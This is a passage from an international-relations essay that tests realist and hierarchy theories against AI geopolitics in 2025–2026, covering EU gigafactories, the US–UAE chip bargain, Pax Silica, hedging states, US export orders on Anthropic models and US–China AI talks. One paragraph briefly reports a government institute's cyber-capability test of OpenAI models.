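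The European Union announced a plan in February 2025 to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres that it calls gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven of them. It offered up to €10 billion of public money and hoped private investors would add at least €20 billion. The first should open around mid-2028. Five American companies expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, roughly twenty times the combined €30 billion for the gigafactories.

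Europe could have afforded more. According to Brookings, EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so the public money for gigafactories is about half of one percent of that. A government that feared for its survival would surely have spent more. Much of the difficulty came from EU members competing over where to put the data centres and whose companies would benefit.

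These programmes also relied on American supplies. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Mistral, France's leading AI company, depends increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and Microsoft's money. The programmes might let a country keep its hospitals and factories running on its own models if the United States withdrew access to better ones, but they would do very little to stop the United States from getting further ahead. It would be a stretch to call this balancing, at least by the standard Brooks and Wohlforth proposed for soft balancing, because Japan would have had good commercial reasons to develop AI for its factories even if the United States had been weaker.

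A realist could reply that the American lead was still too small to alarm other states into balancing, or that, like the lead of Europe's sea powers, it threatened markets more than territory. Both replies are plausible, but they leave little basis in Waltz's theory for predicting when allies would start balancing.

### The Emirati bargain

The United Arab Emirates went furthest in tying its AI plans to the United States. It has money and energy but a small population. Iran lies across the Gulf, and American aircraft use the Emirati air base at Al Dhafra. The country's leading AI company, G42, had worked with Chinese suppliers, but in December 2023 its chief executive told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not otherwise keep its American partners.

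In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed to build an AI campus near Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a first phase of one gigawatt and calls it the largest such project outside the United States. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had 170 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026.

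In return, the UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Washington then let G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. In February 2026, G42 set out plans to control its handling of American chips more tightly (The National, 2026).

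The partnership soon made the UAE a target. The United States went to war with Iran in 2026, and in March Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan 2026) reports that the attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE. A month later, Iran's armed forces released a video that named the Abu Dhabi project as a target and showed it on a map beside the American air base.

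The UAE stayed in the partnership and helped the American campaign. On 10 July 2026 the United States gave it easier access to military equipment and AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) lists Emirati support for the war as one of the reasons.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the terms. The Emirati government and certain American companies may now import advanced AI chips without a licence. Those companies include Amazon and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same right, but they must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep it. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, and an American export control officer works in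 the country to help stop chips from reaching places the US government doesn't want them to go.

Lake's theory explains this case fairly well. The UAE had a dangerous neighbour and close ties to the United States, and it accepted limits on its dealings with China in return for technology and protection. Under the requirement about G42, it would also let Washington decide the nationality of its leading AI company, a power that states usually keep. But Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what becoming an American company involves, so the requirement might mean little more than a new headquarters.

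It is harder to show that the UAE thinks it has a duty to obey. It phased out Chinese hardware to get American chips, an ordinary commercial reason, and the officer stationed there has been monitoring its compliance. It also joined BRICS, a group that includes China, Russia and Iran, in 2024. Any authority the United States has over the UAE seems to cover what happens to American chips but little of the country's diplomacy.

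The war also exposed a weakness in the bargain, because Iran attacked the UAE partly over the presence of American forces there. The UAE was apparently preparing to look after itself even though it had a powerful protector. Reuters reported in September that Emirati planners wanted to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country, put some of them underground and surround them with air defences, though it could not establish whether they had approved the plan.

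### Pooling and hedging

Countries that don't want to depend on one superpower can pool their resources or spread their dependence across several countries. Governments pooled rather little in 2025 and 2026. The main example is the EU, with its shared supercomputers, research programmes and AI law, but the EU existed before 2025.

The larger new group, Pax Silica, is American and aims to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals to models. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan and South Korea. The EU joined in late June, after France initially objected. Brookings remarks that these governments had growing doubts about whether they could trust Washington but backed it because they had built nothing of their own.

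Some governments hedged. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration and also joined China's new organisation. Singapore buys much of its computing from American companies, but in November 2025 its national AI programme based a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen, a Chinese model. Chatham House also counts Japan as a hedger, because it combines American chips and cloud services with Japanese models. This is a weak form of hedging, since Japan relies on the United States and itself, and would have little computing power if Washington cut it off.

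Analysts want governments to do much more. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit part of their public purchasing to joint AI projects, beginning with one built around Noetra. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends small groups of countries whose industries complement one another. The table lists such proposals separately from events.

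| Strategy | What governments had done by late 2026 | What analysts advise |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Taiwan and the Netherlands kept their positions in chipmaking, and Vietnam planned to expand in chip packaging | Chatham House: choose one or two niches and block foreign takeovers of important companies |
| Align | The UAE made its agreement with the United States, and 24 signatories joined Pax Silica | Chatham House: put the terms in writing and keep a way out |
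| Share | The EU invited bids for gigafactories | Brookings: pool purchasing across Europe, Japan and South Korea. Liu: form small coalitions |
| Hedge | Kazakhstan joined both camps, and Singapore combined American and Chinese technology | Chatham House: buy systems that work with several suppliers and reserve money for a quick switch |

Brookings estimates that a serious joint effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national schemes could supply only tens of billions. It also expects the United States to put pressure on governments not to pursue one, for example through licence conditions on chips. The gap between the middle and right-hand columns may therefore persist even if every government agrees with the advice.

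### Whether specialisation makes states different in function

Countries already play very different roles in the AI industry. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026), and the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea leads in memory chips, and the UAE offers energy and land.

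Most of this division of labour is compatible with Waltz's claim that states are alike, because he meant that they perform the same political tasks. Taiwan makes chips, but it also has an army, courts and a tax office, as does the Netherlands. States can specialise economically, as Taiwan does in chips and Brazil does in coffee, and still govern themselves in much the same way.

States have also tried to escape this kind of specialisation when it became dangerous. Liu describes how South Korea developed its own suppliers of chipmaking chemicals after Japan restricted exports of them in 2019. Even the United States, the strongest state, has tried to reduce its dependence. After years of American worry about relying on factories so close to China, TSMC announced in March 2025 that it would raise its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. States therefore act on the fear of dependence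 that Waltz described even when they depend on friends, though doing so is slow and expensive.

Model testing comes closer to a real difference in function, because judging whether a technology is safe is usually a government's job. The British government's AI Security Institute has become one of the most capable testers of American models. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's rating of the models' cyber abilities as "Critical", so the company and the American government have reason to take notice.

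The United States has its own centre for testing AI models, and it may ignore the findings of Britain's AI Security Institute, which are only advice. The two governments have therefore not divided a political task between them, as they would have if the United States stopped testing models itself and treated British findings as binding. The institute also needs the cooperation of American companies, which is normal for a respected laboratory but odd for a regulator.

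None of these states had clearly handed over part of its government or defence because of AI, as functional differentiation in Waltz's sense would require. Iceland's reliance on others for its defence is a better example of such differentiation than anything in the AI industry.

### An American right to decide

The United States decides who may buy American chips and use American models, but every state controls its own exports. The American lead creates hierarchy only if another state accepts that Washington may decide matters that state would otherwise decide for itself.

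In June 2026, Washington ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not require foreign governments to do anything. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department let some customers use Mythos 5 again, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and institutions.

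Allies lost access along with everyone else, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. At least one allied government body did not have to wait long, since Britain's institute was testing Mythos 5 by July. But the episode is evidence of dependence, because foreign users lost access without being given an order they could accept or refuse.

The EU joined Pax Silica that same month and invited bids for its gigafactories the next, but it had been discussing both for some time, so the timing is weak evidence of the effects on allies. Taken alone, the dates would suggest that the EU drew closer to Washington while also seeking more independence.

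Chipmaking equipment is a better test, because the United States has tried to control what foreign companies sell, through rules that cover some equipment made abroad with American technology. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China largely as Washington wished, but under Dutch law and citing Dutch security. In September 2024 it took over the licensing of two older ASML machines that the United States had been restricting under its own rules. The Dutch thus cooperated without conceding that the decision was Washington's. By Lake's standard, a leader that must persuade its partners each time has influence but not authority.

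On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to 35 governments that had signed an earlier American statement on AI. According to Brookings, the draft described membership of Pax Silica as incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If it did, Kazakhstan would have to choose between the two camps, and European governments might have to ask whether they could start their own coalition.

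A government that left China's organisation because it thought Washington was entitled to ask would be better evidence of authority than one that left for fear of losing chips, which would again show dependence. The public record of 2025 and 2026 contains nothing very similar to this. The UAE's deadline in April 2027 may be the next informative case.

### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China also began talking about AI in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, Axios reported that Washington had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control.

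The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Without a written text, each government can interpret the agreement in its own way.

Structural realists find agreements like a channel for incidents easiest to explain, because they protect both sides from accidents without weakening either. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and continued to build missiles. The American rule on rented chips took effect in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, so the talks had not ended the contest. Neither government had agreed to slow down, but the talks suggest that both saw some shared danger in AI, which is a condition for the self-interested pause that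 Roussel and colleagues modelled.

### AI companies as political actors

Private companies own most of the resources that make up the American lead. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The American government built the first atomic bombs itself, but it spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

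This gives the companies some power to refuse their own government. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, even though American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations takes the dispute as a sign that nobody has settled whether companies or the state should govern AI, though it finds little doubt that the Communist Party is in charge in China.

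The June order suggests that the American state was more firmly in charge than the Pentagon dispute implies. Anthropic had some of the most capable models in the world, and it withdrew them when the government told it whom to exclude. AI companies had no armies, and their data centres stood on territory that states controlled. They therefore fell well short of Waltz's condition that non-state actors rival the great powers. Their position was closer to that of the East India Company in London, where Parliament could overrule it, than in Bengal.

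American AI companies have a stronger position with smaller states. Britain's AI testers need the companies' cooperation, and the Emirati AI campus needs them as partners and customers. In depending on the United States, these governments partly depend on a few companies, whose interests can differ from the US government's.
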